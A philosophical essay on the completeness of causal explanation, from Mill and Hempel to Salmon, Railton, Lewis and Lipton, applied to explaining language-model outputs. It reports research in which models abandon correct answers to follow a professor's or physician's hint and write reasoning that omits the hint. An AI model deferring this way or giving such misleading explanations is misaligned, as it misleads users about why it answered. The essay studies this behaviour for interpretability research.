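# How complete a causal explanation must be, and what this means for explaining an AI system's behaviour

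## What a complete explanation would be, and where an AI system's causes lie

A causal explanation gives information about what brought an event about. Philosophers disagree over how much information it must give, because any ordinary event has more causes than a person could list, and every explanation people give leaves most of them out. Researchers explaining the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same difficulty. A system's output depends on the text it receives, on billions of internal numbers, and on the data that shaped those numbers. In both fields, the basic question is whether omitting a cause is enough to make an explanation defective.

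In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash with several causes: the road was icy, a tire was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was approaching. These causes acted together, and if any one had been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less probable. Each has causes of its own, which Lewis traces as far back as the driver's upbringing and the birth of his paternal grandmother. Suppose a mechanic reports that the car crashed because of its bald tire. The report would not need to mention the grandmother's birth, but whether it should mention the ice depends on the reader. The bald tire may be enough of an explanation for the car's owner, but a council deciding whether to grit the road would need to know about the ice.

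The AI example concerns a language model, a program that takes a text (the prompt) and continues it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) show a model called QwQ-32B-Preview answering a multiple-choice question about which culture, previously known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose A, Mississippian. When the prompt began with an added sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was B, the model chose B, Hohokam. One of its replies said that Mississippian seemed the better fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another reply linked the Hohokam to the temple mounds and to maize and squash, gave B as the answer, and did not mention the professor.

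### Basic terms

The explanandum is the thing to be explained. In Lewis's example, it is the crash. In the professor example, it could be a single output (the model's answer of B) or a pattern of behaviour (the model's tendency to follow professors). A good explanation of one may do little to explain the other.

A factor is causally relevant if changing it would, in some circumstances, have changed the explanandum (the thing being explained). This definition relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as that the car would have stayed on the road with a good tire. Because the definition says "in some circumstances", the bald tire counts as relevant even if the ice that night was thick enough to send any car off the road, since on a damp road the tire could still have determined the outcome.

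Anyone with access to a language model can check a counterfactual by changing a prompt and rerunning it, which nobody can do with a crash. An intervention is a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) give a clean example in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with an added line recommending one option, so any difference in the result had to come from that line. They also tried a line that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B"), to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of seeing the letter.

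Even so, one changed answer does not quite establish that the hint caused the change. Chua and Evans found that models switch answers about 1 to 5 percent of the time because of randomness and sensitivity to wording, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent for most of the cues they studied in reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, counts a hint as influential only if the answer changes to the one the hint named. This excludes some chance switches, since a random change will often land on an option the hint didn't name.

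### Falsehood, omission and misleading omission

People who criticise an explanation often confuse three faults. An explanation may contain a falsehood, as when the mechanic blames brakes that were in fact working. It may omit something true, as when the mechanic names the tire and leaves out the ice. Or it may mislead by omission. Suppose the mechanic knows that the owner is wondering whether to sue the council, and writes a thorough page on every part of the car that blames the tire and never mentions the ice. Every sentence is true, but the owner comes away believing that the road was sound. *Lying vs Misleading*, from the philosophy index PhilPapers, describes a misleading speaker as one who says something true that causes the hearer to infer something false.

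In his list of ways an act of explaining can go wrong, Lewis separates misinformation from insufficient information and treats both as matters of degree. He lists separately the explainer's failure to correct a false belief that the recipient already holds about the causes. This is close to misleading by omission, except that the false belief was there beforehand.

Writers on lying make similar distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, if a lie requires a statement, then no one can lie by saying nothing. But the handbook chapter *Lying and Omissions* (2018) says half-truths can be just as misleading and dangerous as outright lies, and it analyses them using two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Under the maxim of Quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false, and under the maxim of Quantity,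 they should be as informative as the conversation requires. The mechanic's page follows Quality but breaks Quantity. It misleads the owner, who assumes the mechanic is following both maxims and so takes silence about the road as evidence that nothing was wrong with it.

Much of this literature concerns what speakers believe and intend. For example, the article *Lying, deception, and related concepts* includes an intention to deceive among the conditions that together suffice for a lie. Whether a language model has intentions is contested, but none of the three faults depends on it. Detecting them requires the text, the facts, and some idea of what a reader would conclude.

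The QwQ reply that never mentions the professor has all three. It links the wrong culture to the temple mounds, it omits the professor, and because it reads as reasoning that leads up to an answer, it invites the reader to think that the model would have chosen B anyway. The run without the hint shows otherwise. The faults can also come apart. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, report a question about a diabetic patient on which the model Gemma-2-9B wrote the same correct physiology with and without a physician's wrong hint. It then picked the right option in one case and the hinted option in the other. The stated physiology was true, and the omitted factor was the one that moved the answer. (An attentive reader could still have noticed a problem, since the option chosen contradicted the physiology.)

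Zaman and Srivastava (2025) rely on the same distinction in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They object that tests built on unmentioned hints confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness, which is a mismatch between an explanation and the computation behind the output. Their objection has force because every explanation leaves something out. An omission is a defect only if some standard requires the explanation to include what was omitted.

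### How a language model arrives at an answer

Applying any such standard to a language model requires some idea of how the model works. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Failure by Interference* (2025) summarises. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to every token's list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Within a layer, several attention heads working in parallel carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's list separately.

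A network's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular prompt.

After the last layer, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the model converts the list for the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

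p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

An invented example with only two candidate answers, A and B, shows how a hint can affect a model's answer. Without the hint, A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.5, which gives A a probability of about 82 percent. Yao and colleagues call A's lead of 1.5 the gap, and the amount by which a suggestion reduces it the push. If the professor's opinion has a push of 1.8, B moves ahead by 0.3 and becomes the answer, with a probability of about 57 percent. If a stranger's opinion has a push of 0.9, A stays ahead, with a probability of about 65 percent. The stranger's opinion considerably weakens the model's preference for A without changing which answer it prefers. Whether an explanation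 should mention the stranger therefore depends on whether it is meant to explain which answer the model prefers or how strongly it prefers it.

Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate text one token at a time, computing each token from the text before it, so a chain of thought can be a cause of the answer as well as an explanation of it. It may affect the answer strongly but explain it badly, or the reverse.

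### Input, internal computation and training

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for explaining a model's output by whether they look for causes in the features of the input, the model's internal components, or its training data. The professor example has causes in all three.

The obvious cause in the input is the added sentence, but parts of that sentence matter separately. Joswin and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to people of four medical ranks, and the models accepted it more often the higher the rank. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15 percent when the hint came from a board-certified physician, while the same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. The explanation "the prompt contained a hint" is therefore true but omits a relevant factor, the rank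 of the person the hint was attributed to.

To find causes in the internal computation, researchers mostly use ablation: they remove one part of the network's computation, or replace its value with an uninformative one, and see what happens to the output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common versions. Zero ablation replaces the part's value with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with the value it takes on some other, randomly chosen input. Everything else in the model stays fixed. The importance of a part A in a model M is then

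Δ = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P measures how far the predictions stray, on average, from those of the original model.

A large Δ can overstate a part's importance. Li and Janson point out that a replacement value deletes the information the part was carrying, but may also feed the later layers a signal that belongs to a different input, or one they never received in training. This second effect, which they call spoofing, makes the part look more important than it is. To reduce it, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. In tests on the small model GPT-2, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the median part had only 11 percent of the importance that zero ablation had assigned to it, so the choice of zero accounted for the rest.

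Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, applied this type of intervention to a case similar to the professor example, in which the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)". They selected science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user's remark. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the remark into the run with it, and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method identified a group of early heads that carry the user's opinion, several layers before the model determines its answer. Ablating a few of these heads removed most of the deference and barely lowered accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion.

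That is good evidence that these heads are causally relevant, but it applies to a limited range of cases. In the other two models that Chen and colleagues studied, the opinion was spread over more heads. When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same.

An ablation that changes little is weaker evidence of irrelevance than it looks. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes three heads that can stand in for one another, so removing one may have little effect while the other two still work. Like the example of the bald tire on thick ice, this is a reason to define a part's relevance by whether it would make a difference in some circumstances.

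The remaining causes lie in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on selected prompts with suitable responses, and preference alignment trains it on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Many researchers have blamed preference alignment for models' deference to users. Yang and colleagues tested three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions, and found that each model showed at least 92 percent as much deference after instruction tuning as it did after preference alignment.

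Yao and colleagues traced the influence of professors further back, in 13 versions of models from five lineages. Every model that had only been pre-trained already gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. Backing down when a user objects to an answer was largely absent at that stage but present in every later version. Yang and colleagues, however, recorded high rates of backing down in pre-trained models too. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals of increasing strength and had another model judge the written replies.

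The three locations are parts of one process. Training fixed the weights, the weights and the prompt fixed the activations, and the activations fixed the probabilities. An account of the opinion-carrying heads can show how the professor's view affected the answer on one occasion without explaining why the network has such heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a matching distinction by the philosopher Wesley Salmon between etiological explanation, which traces the history that led to an event, and constitutive explanation, which describes the internal mechanisms at work.

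Whether an explanation confined to one of these locations could be complete depends on what "complete" means. A complete explanation might have to include all the conditions that together suffice for the effect, or the entire history behind those conditions. It might instead need only enough to answer the question someone asked, or only the factors that affect whether the effect occurs at all. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each is discussed separately, starting with the most demanding.

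## The whole cause and the whole causal history

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it. Suppose a man eats a certain dish and dies. People would say the dish killed him, but the same dish need not kill everyone who eats it. His death followed from the dish together with his constitution, his health and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. According to Mill, none of these conditions is, strictly speaking, the cause on its own, and a statement of the cause that omits any of them is incomplete.

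Mill thought people pick out "the cause" capriciously. When a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, they mention the slip but not his weight, which was just as necessary. A stone thrown into water sinks because the earth attracts it, it is close enough to the earth and it is denser than water, and in conversation any one of these can be called the cause. An absence can also be called the cause, as when people say the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel had left his post. Mill therefore included negative conditions in the whole cause. He put these conditions under one heading, the absence of counteracting causes, to avoid listing everything that could have prevented the effect.

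Mill required the full list of conditions only of someone aiming at accuracy. In everyday explanations, he allowed speakers to leave out conditions that their hearers would assume anyway or that didn't matter for the purpose at hand.

The whole cause of a language model's answer is unusually easy to obtain. In the professor example, it consists of the prompt, the weights, the program that runs the model and the rule for choosing each token, provided that the hardware works properly. Anyone who has all of these can reproduce the answer B. But most of the work of explaining such a system's behaviour comes after listing the sufficient conditions, because someone could have all the files without knowing that the professor's sentence changed the answer.

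An event also has more than one whole cause. Lewis points out in *Causal Explanation* that if a set of conditions at one time is enough for an event, then so are other sets at later times, and perhaps at earlier ones. The state of the car, the road and the driver one second before a crash may be enough to produce it, and so may their state half a second before. In a language model, the prompt and the weights fix the probabilities of the next token. The activations halfway through the layers, together with the weights of the remaining layers, also fix them, as do the final scores on their own. A list of the final scores would therefore meet Mill's standard without mentioning the professor.

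### Completeness relative to a description

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* sets a more modest standard for completeness. It treats an explanation as an argument whose premises state laws and particular facts, and whose conclusion, the explanandum, states what happened. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"). Such an explanation is complete if its premises logically imply the explanandum exactly as worded.

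Some explanations are incomplete in a harmless way. Someone who says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan has left out the relevant laws, but could add them. Hempel calls this an elliptical explanation. A partial explanation has a more serious gap, because its premises would not imply the conclusion even if the speaker added everything that listeners take for granted. Hempel's example comes from Sigmund Freud, who noticed that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under a September date in his notes. Freud had few patients at the time, and one had announced that she would arrive on October 20, so he concluded that the slip expressed a wish for that day to come. Even if we grant Freud a general law that slips express strong wishes, as Hempel does, the premises imply only that Freud's slip would express the wish in some form, not that he would write that particular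 date in that place.

Hempel believed that many explanations in psychoanalysis and history are partial in this way and so explain less than they appear to. He called an even vaguer account an "explanation sketch", an outline that further work might turn into a proper argument.

The same test applies to the QwQ model from the previous section. A law about how strongly the model defers to professors might imply that it would choose B on this question, but not that one reply would mention the professor and another would talk about temple mounds and maize. The explanation would be complete for the choice of option but partial for the text of the reply.

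An argument can formally count as a partial explanation of a property without helping to explain it. Hempel notes that an explanation of one property of a thing is, formally, a partial explanation of almost any other property it has. For example, an argument that shows why a rod is hot also shows that the rod is either hot or scratched. It therefore places the rod in a wider class that contains all scratched things, but it does not help explain why the rod is scratched.

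Hempel also considered two stronger kinds of completeness and rejected both. One requires explaining every aspect of an event. For the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, that would include its exact timing, the path of the lava, the temperature at every point, the fate of every person and animal, and the fact that certain victims' remains are now in a museum in Naples. The list has no end, so nobody could fully describe the eruption, let alone explain it. People can still sensibly ask why it lasted as many hours as it did, because that is a fact a sentence can state.

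The other kind, which Hempel calls explanatory closure, would require explaining every law and fact that the explanation relies on. That leads to an infinite regress, and Hempel thought anyone who looked for such closure had misunderstood what explanation is. He therefore treated deductive completeness as a standard that explanations can meet, and did not accept the other two even as ideals.

### Every factor that changes the probability

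The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked for something different, namely every factor that affects how probable the outcome was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists his statistical-relevance model among the alternatives that philosophers developed after Hempel's. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

that is, if the outcome is more or less probable among the members of A that have C than among the members of A in general. To explain why a member of A had the outcome B, one gives the probability of B in the whole class, divides the class into cells, gives the probability of B in each cell, and says which cell the case belongs to. The division has to follow two rules. No relevant factor may be able to split any cell further, and no two cells may have the same probability. The ban on further splitting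 means that the explanation has to include everything relevant, while the ban on equal probabilities keeps out whatever is irrelevant.

Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 prompts that each suggest a wrong answer, and the model adopts the suggestion 250 times. If we treat this share as a probability, the model's probability of adopting the suggestion is 0.25.

| Who made the suggestion | Question | Prompts | Adopted | Probability |
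|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Hard | 250 | 150 | 0.60 |
| Professor | Easy | 250 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Stranger | Hard | 250 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Stranger | Easy | 250 | 25 | 0.10 |

The question's difficulty makes no difference when the suggestion comes from a stranger, so the two bottom rows merge and three cells remain. If the model adopted a professor's suggestion on a hard question, the explanation consists of the overall probability of adoption (0.25), the probabilities in the three cells (0.60, 0.20 and 0.10), and the fact that this case was in the first cell. If someone then finds that the 0.60 is an average of 0.80 for suggestions at the start of the prompt and 0.40 for suggestions at the end, the three-cell explanation fails Salmon's test, even though all its numbers are still correct.

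The model handles an example, due to Salmon, that is a problem for Hempel's account. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The law that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant implies that he will not, so the argument meets the test of deductive completeness, even though the pills had nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon's model excludes the pills from the explanation because a man's probability of becoming pregnant is zero whether he takes them or not.

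Of the standards discussed so far, Salmon's most plainly requires an explanation to include every relevant factor. By this standard, people would almost never have an explanation, since they can rarely be sure that no further factor would split a cell. If a process is deterministic, the splitting continues until the outcome has a probability of 0 or 1 in every cell.

A different objection is that a factor can be statistically relevant by accident. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, imagines a coin that lands heads by genuine chance, with a probability of one half on each toss. Over a long series, it happens to land heads on every even-numbered toss and on no others. Judged by frequencies, the number of the toss seems to determine the result, but it had no influence on any of them. Railton concludes that relevance depends on whether a factor enters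 into the probabilities themselves, and that the statistics are only evidence of this. The objection is strong in principle, but researchers can usually expose such a coincidence in a model by running it thousands more times, which is impossible with a historical event such as a revolution.

### The whole story as an ideal

Two philosophers kept the idea of a complete explanation without requiring anyone to give one. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, describes an "ideal explanatory text" for each event. When the event has causes, the text contains every link in the causal network that led to it, full descriptions of the mechanisms, and derivations of the laws involved from deeper theory, all at every level of analysis. If time had no beginning, or if it is infinitely divisible, the text would be infinitely long.

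Actual explanations give varying amounts of information about this text, and Railton ranks several by how much they give. Saying that a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed "because it was unstable" ranks near the bottom, though it at least rules out a collision with another particle. Saying that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium ranks a little higher. Saying that a lobster is blue because of a rare random mutation ranks higher still, since this identifies the process and gives a rough idea of its probability. Textbook accounts in physics and chemistry rank much higher.

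One objection is that no scientist has ever tried or wanted to write such a text. Railton replies that the ideal is to be able, at least in principle, to write any part of it on demand. A chemist may not care where a reagent came from, but a geologist or a cosmologist does, and together the sciences cover most of the causal links. Our understanding of an event is incomplete to the extent that nobody could fill in its links. Completeness is therefore a goal for a whole field of research, and a single explanation is not defective for falling short of it.

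Lewis reaches a similar position from a simpler starting point. He thinks any truth about an event's causal history partly explains the event. This history consists of the event, everything it depends on, everything those things depend on, and so on. Lewis calls the strongest true statement about this history the whole explanation. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey so much, and he holds that every feasible answer to a why-question is partial.

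One reason for this is the size of causal histories, which Lewis says are either infinite or "merely enormous". Their causal chains also split and rejoin. In his crash example, whatever in the driver's childhood made him reckless led both to his drinking and to the bald tire.

Another reason is that causal chains are dense. There are always other stages between the ones we list, so following a chain back as far as it goes would still not complete it. The blind corner and the oncoming car made the driver swerve. The swerve, together with the ice and the bald tire, made the car skid. The skid, together with the drink, made him brake, which made things worse. These are only a few of the stages in the last second before the crash.

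Lewis adds that there is no single right way to divide a causal history into causes. The baldness of the tire consists of the baldness of its inner half and its outer half. The driver's drunkenness consists of many separate impairments, several of which may have contributed in different ways. Any standard based on counting causes, such as "80 percent of the causes", therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as one cause. In a neural network, a researcher might count layers, attention heads or individual weights and get a different percentage each time.

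On these grounds, Lewis rejects Hempel's idea that a full deductive argument is the right amount of explanation. Such an argument completes a set of jointly sufficient causes, but Lewis sees nothing special in that, since an explanation could also complete some other kind of set, such as one with seventeen members. The argument gives a cross-section of the causal history and may leave out the earlier causes or the mechanism that the questioner wanted to know about. Hempel had compared a vague causal claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is worthless until the treasure is found. Lewis replies that the treasure is scattered over the sea bed from a shipwreck, so nobody will find it all, but each coin is worth having and helps in finding more.

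An explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause. If a CIA agent was present when a foreign leader dropped dead, and someone explains that this was a coincidence, we learn that the recent causal history of the death does not include a plot. Such negative information is also valuable when explaining an AI system's behaviour. For example, a user may want to know that a loan decision did not depend on race.

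Neither account gives a general way to measure how complete an explanation is. Railton admits that he has no adequate theory of the kind of information he relies on. He can say that a statement carries at least as much information as anything it implies, so "the road was icy and the tire was bald" is at least as informative as "the tire was bald". But if one explanation of the answer B cites the professor's sentence and another cites the attention heads that carried the opinion, neither implies the other, so this rule cannot rank them. Railton also concedes that, on his definition, someone who says only that the ideal text has more than a hundred words has told us something explanatory. He accepts this, but places such remarks at the very bottom of the scale. Anyone who wants to say that one explanation is more complete than another will usually have to supply their own measure.

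### Interference and chance

Mill's standard can be met only if some set of conditions guarantees the effect. We can test this by taking a cause that seems sufficient and adding something that would block its effect. For example, opening the only circuit that connects a lamp to its power supply does not guarantee that the lamp goes out. Railton (1978) observes that if enough atoms near the lamp had undergone radioactive decay at the right moment, the electrons they emitted could have kept it glowing. Similarly, popular support does not guarantee that a revolution succeeds, because the revolution would have failed if all the unstable atoms on earth had split in rapid succession.

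Mill could answer that the whole cause includes the absence of counteracting causes. The whole cause is then still sufficient for the effect, but the list of its conditions is impossible to finish. "Nothing interfered" covers an endless number of absences, and someone who says it may not know what most of them are. This matters little in practice when the possible interference is as unlikely as Railton's. It matters more when the interference is common, as with a drug that works only in patients who are not taking a certain other drug.

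Chance is a deeper problem, because it may mean that nothing guarantees the effect. Railton's main case is the decay of an atom of uranium-238. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, two such atoms can be in exactly the same state and surroundings, and one may decay while the other does not. The probability that an atom will decay within a time t is

1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is a constant for that kind of atom. Railton gives the average life of a uranium-238 atom as 6.5 billion years, which makes the probability of decay within any one year about 1.5 in ten billion. His explanation of a decay has three parts. It derives the law from quantum theory, applies the law to the atom to get the probability, and adds that the atom did in fact decay. If the theory is right, there is nothing further to know. The explanation is then as full as it could be even though it cites no sufficient cause,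 so completeness cannot in general mean sufficiency. (Lewis agrees that chance events have explanations, but denies that anyone can explain why a chance process had one result rather than another.)

A version of this question arises when a language model's software draws tokens at random. The software normally uses a pseudorandom number generator, whose results all follow from a starting number called the seed. The draw is therefore not a matter of chance in Railton's sense, and a list of sufficient conditions would have to include the seed, though hardly anyone would want to hear about it. Railton argues in a later paper that probabilities can still explain an outcome of a deterministic process, because they can show that the result would have been much the same under a wide range of starting conditions. If a model answers B under 95 percent of seeds, that is worth knowing, and the particular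 seed adds very little.

Some relevant factors work against the outcome. Railton describes a herbicide that reduces a milkweed plant's probability of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. If a sprayed plant survives, he includes the spraying in the explanation because it helped determine the plant's probability of survival. Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, separates such factors from the contributing causes. Bubonic plague kills 50 to 90 percent of untreated patients, and antibiotics such as tetracycline reduce this to 5 to 10 percent. If a treated patient dies, Humphreys would say that he died because of the infection, despite the tetracycline. On his account, the explanation proper includes only what follows "because", while the "despite" clause shows whether the contributing causes met with any opposition.

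The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether a complete explanation has to include opposing factors. Humphreys's wording seems more useful for AI systems because, unlike a list of relevant factors, it shows whether each factor favoured or opposed the choice, as in "The model chose B because of the professor's opinion, despite its own preference for A."

Humphreys also insists that an explanation can be both true and incomplete. Researchers who identified a virus as the cause of AIDS could explain their patients' illness, though they knew that other factors raised or lowered the risk. Geophysicists can explain changes in the earth's rotation by citing several influences, including friction from the tides, while knowing that they have yet to discover others. They are not leaving these out to suit an audience. Later discoveries can add to such an explanation without making any of it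 false.

His analysis of causation itself, in *The Chances of Explanation*, is stricter and includes three completeness requirements. Devito (2022), in *Completeness and Indeterministic Causation*, rejects the analysis because applying these requirements to real cases, he argues, forces us to treat causally irrelevant factors as relevant. The birth control pills show that a demand for completeness can also let in irrelevant factors under Hempel's model, where the pills help to complete a valid argument. Lewis adds that banning unnecessary premises does not solve this, because the premise about the pills is necessary if the argument's only law is that nobody who takes them becomes pregnant.

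### Two complete explanations of one event

A complete explanation might seem to leave no room for another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a similar principle, that no event has two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. He was concerned with whether a human action could be explained by the person's reasons if it could also be fully explained in terms of the brain.

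Hempel had already described an apparent counterexample. Someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time, and it gets longer. One argument starts from the law that copper rods lengthen when heated, and another from the law that they lengthen under stress. Each implies that the rod got longer. Hempel accepts both as complete, and thinks it groundless to object that each leaves out one of the factors. But he thinks neither can explain why the rod lengthened by a particular amount, because that explanation would have to include the heat, the stress and a law about their combined effect.

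A defender of Kim can reply that an explanation mentioning only the heat leaves out another cause, and so is incomplete even as an answer to the simpler question. Both sides can agree on all the facts about the rod. They differ over whether "complete" means that the premises imply the explanandum or that they include every cause.

Kim's principle limits explanations of an AI system's behaviour less than it may seem to, because it applies only to independent explanations. One person might explain the answer B by the professor's sentence, and another by the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. If the sentence affected the answer through those heads, the two explanations are not independent, and both can be correct.

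Hempel also discusses a much stricter requirement, proposed by the philosopher Michael Scriven, that an acceptable explanation must fit every known fact about the circumstances. Scriven imagined a bridge that saboteurs destroy with dynamite just before an atomic bomb reaches it. A law about atomic bombs and bridges seems to imply that the bridge would be destroyed, and Scriven wanted to rule out the bomb as an explanation. Hempel replies that requiring explanations to be true is enough to rule it out, because the bomb explanation falsely assumes that there was still a bridge for the bomb to destroy. He adds that Scriven's rule would oblige an explanation of the bridge's destruction to account for the size and position of every fragment.

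### When people notice that something is missing

None of these standards describes how people judge explanations. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, propose that people judge an explanation complete if they can picture it as a single possibility. A chain (A causes B, and B causes C) requires one picture, while two causes of the same effect (A causes C, and B causes C) and two effects of the same cause (A causes B, and A causes C) each require two. They therefore predict that chains will seem more complete.

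To test this, the researchers asked 51 people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations of why an event C had happened. The explanations were about invented things, so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. In one, releasing a valve causes a factory device called a Zindo to engage a pump, which causes it to narrow an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). A second experiment, with 50 people, left out the explanations with only one causal statement.

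| Form of explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of two statements | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Two causes of one effect | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Two effects of one cause | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Single statement (A causes C) | 2.71 | Not included |

The chains of two statements scored higher than both of the other two-statement forms in each experiment, and the differences were statistically significant. The results for single statements went against the theory, because single statements also form one picture but participants rated them about as low as the forms that need two pictures. Korman and Khemlani conclude that an explanation with only one causal link seems incomplete, whatever its form.

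Part of the result fits Lewis's account just as well. An explanation that gives two effects of one cause names only one cause of C, since B is a side effect. It therefore contains less information about C's history than a chain does, and should seem less complete. Comparing chains with pairs of separate causes is more informative, because both name two causes of C. Chains still scored about half a point higher. Some participants may have read the separate causes as alternatives, either of which could have produced C, and so wondered which one did.

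Even the best-rated form scored only a little above the middle of the scale, and the explanations were very short, so these results are a limited guide to how people judge longer ones. They do suggest that a chain of causes seems more complete than a list of the same number of separate causes. A mechanic who says that the swerve caused the skid and the skid caused the crash may seem more thorough than one who lists the ice and the bald tire. A chain of thought usually has this form too, so it could seem complete to a reader whether or not it mentions the professor.

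## Contrastive explanation: why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why a train was late may want to know why it was late rather than on time, or why it was late when other trains were not. Philosophers call the alternative the foil and call such questions contrastive. An answer can leave out any cause that does not help explain the difference between what happened and the foil.

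*Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not stocking enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

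### Which causes an answer can omit

Lewis proposes that the answer to a contrastive question should leave out whatever would also have been in the causal history of the alternative. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains also helped to bring him to Melbourne, but he leaves it out because it would equally have helped to bring him to the other places. Stressing a word can do the same job as "rather than". Asked why he *flew* to Brisbane, Lewis says he had too little time to take the train, and does not mention his reasons for wanting to be there.

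Lipton thinks this rule counts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, since it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. The rule does worse when the fact and the foil concern different people. Suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a late complication of the disease. Smith's infection cannot explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. Under Lewis's rule, it can, because Smith's infection would not have caused paresis in Jones.

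Lipton's alternative is the difference condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes from his 1990 paper. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Smith's syphilis therefore explains the contrast only if Jones did not have syphilis, and the Monash invitation explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford did not invite him. Lipton compares this to Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for the cause of an effect among the differences between a case with the effect and a similar case without it.

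The condition gives the right answer in these examples, but Lipton admits that it is too simple. He has no general account of which events correspond. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. Some contrasts also lack a second case to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and this explanation doesn't involve comparing it with another thermometer.

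The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question contrasts what happened with a set of alternatives, called the contrast class, which depends on the context. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "Adam", the alternatives are other people who might have eaten it, and with the stress on "apple", they are other things Adam might have eaten. An answer has to explain more when the contrast class is large than when there is a single foil. If a model chooses B on a question with four options, whatever explains why it chose B rather than A may not explain why it chose B rather than C or D.

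### Whether contrastive questions reduce to plain ones

If every contrastive question could be reduced to a plain question, contrast would add nothing to the earlier standards. Gijsbers (2018) distinguishes two views of what is being explained. It is either a simple item, such as a fact or an event, or a contrast between that item and alternatives incompatible with it. Lipton considers a proposal of the first kind, which he links to the philosopher Dennis Temple. On this proposal, one answers "why P rather than Q?" by explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q.

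Lipton replies that P often does not rule out Q. Smith and Jones, for example, could both have developed paresis. Even when P does rule out Q, the proposal implies that an explanation of P explains equally well why P occurred rather than any foil it rules out. But suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he and Williams do particularly well and Christie does not. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams.

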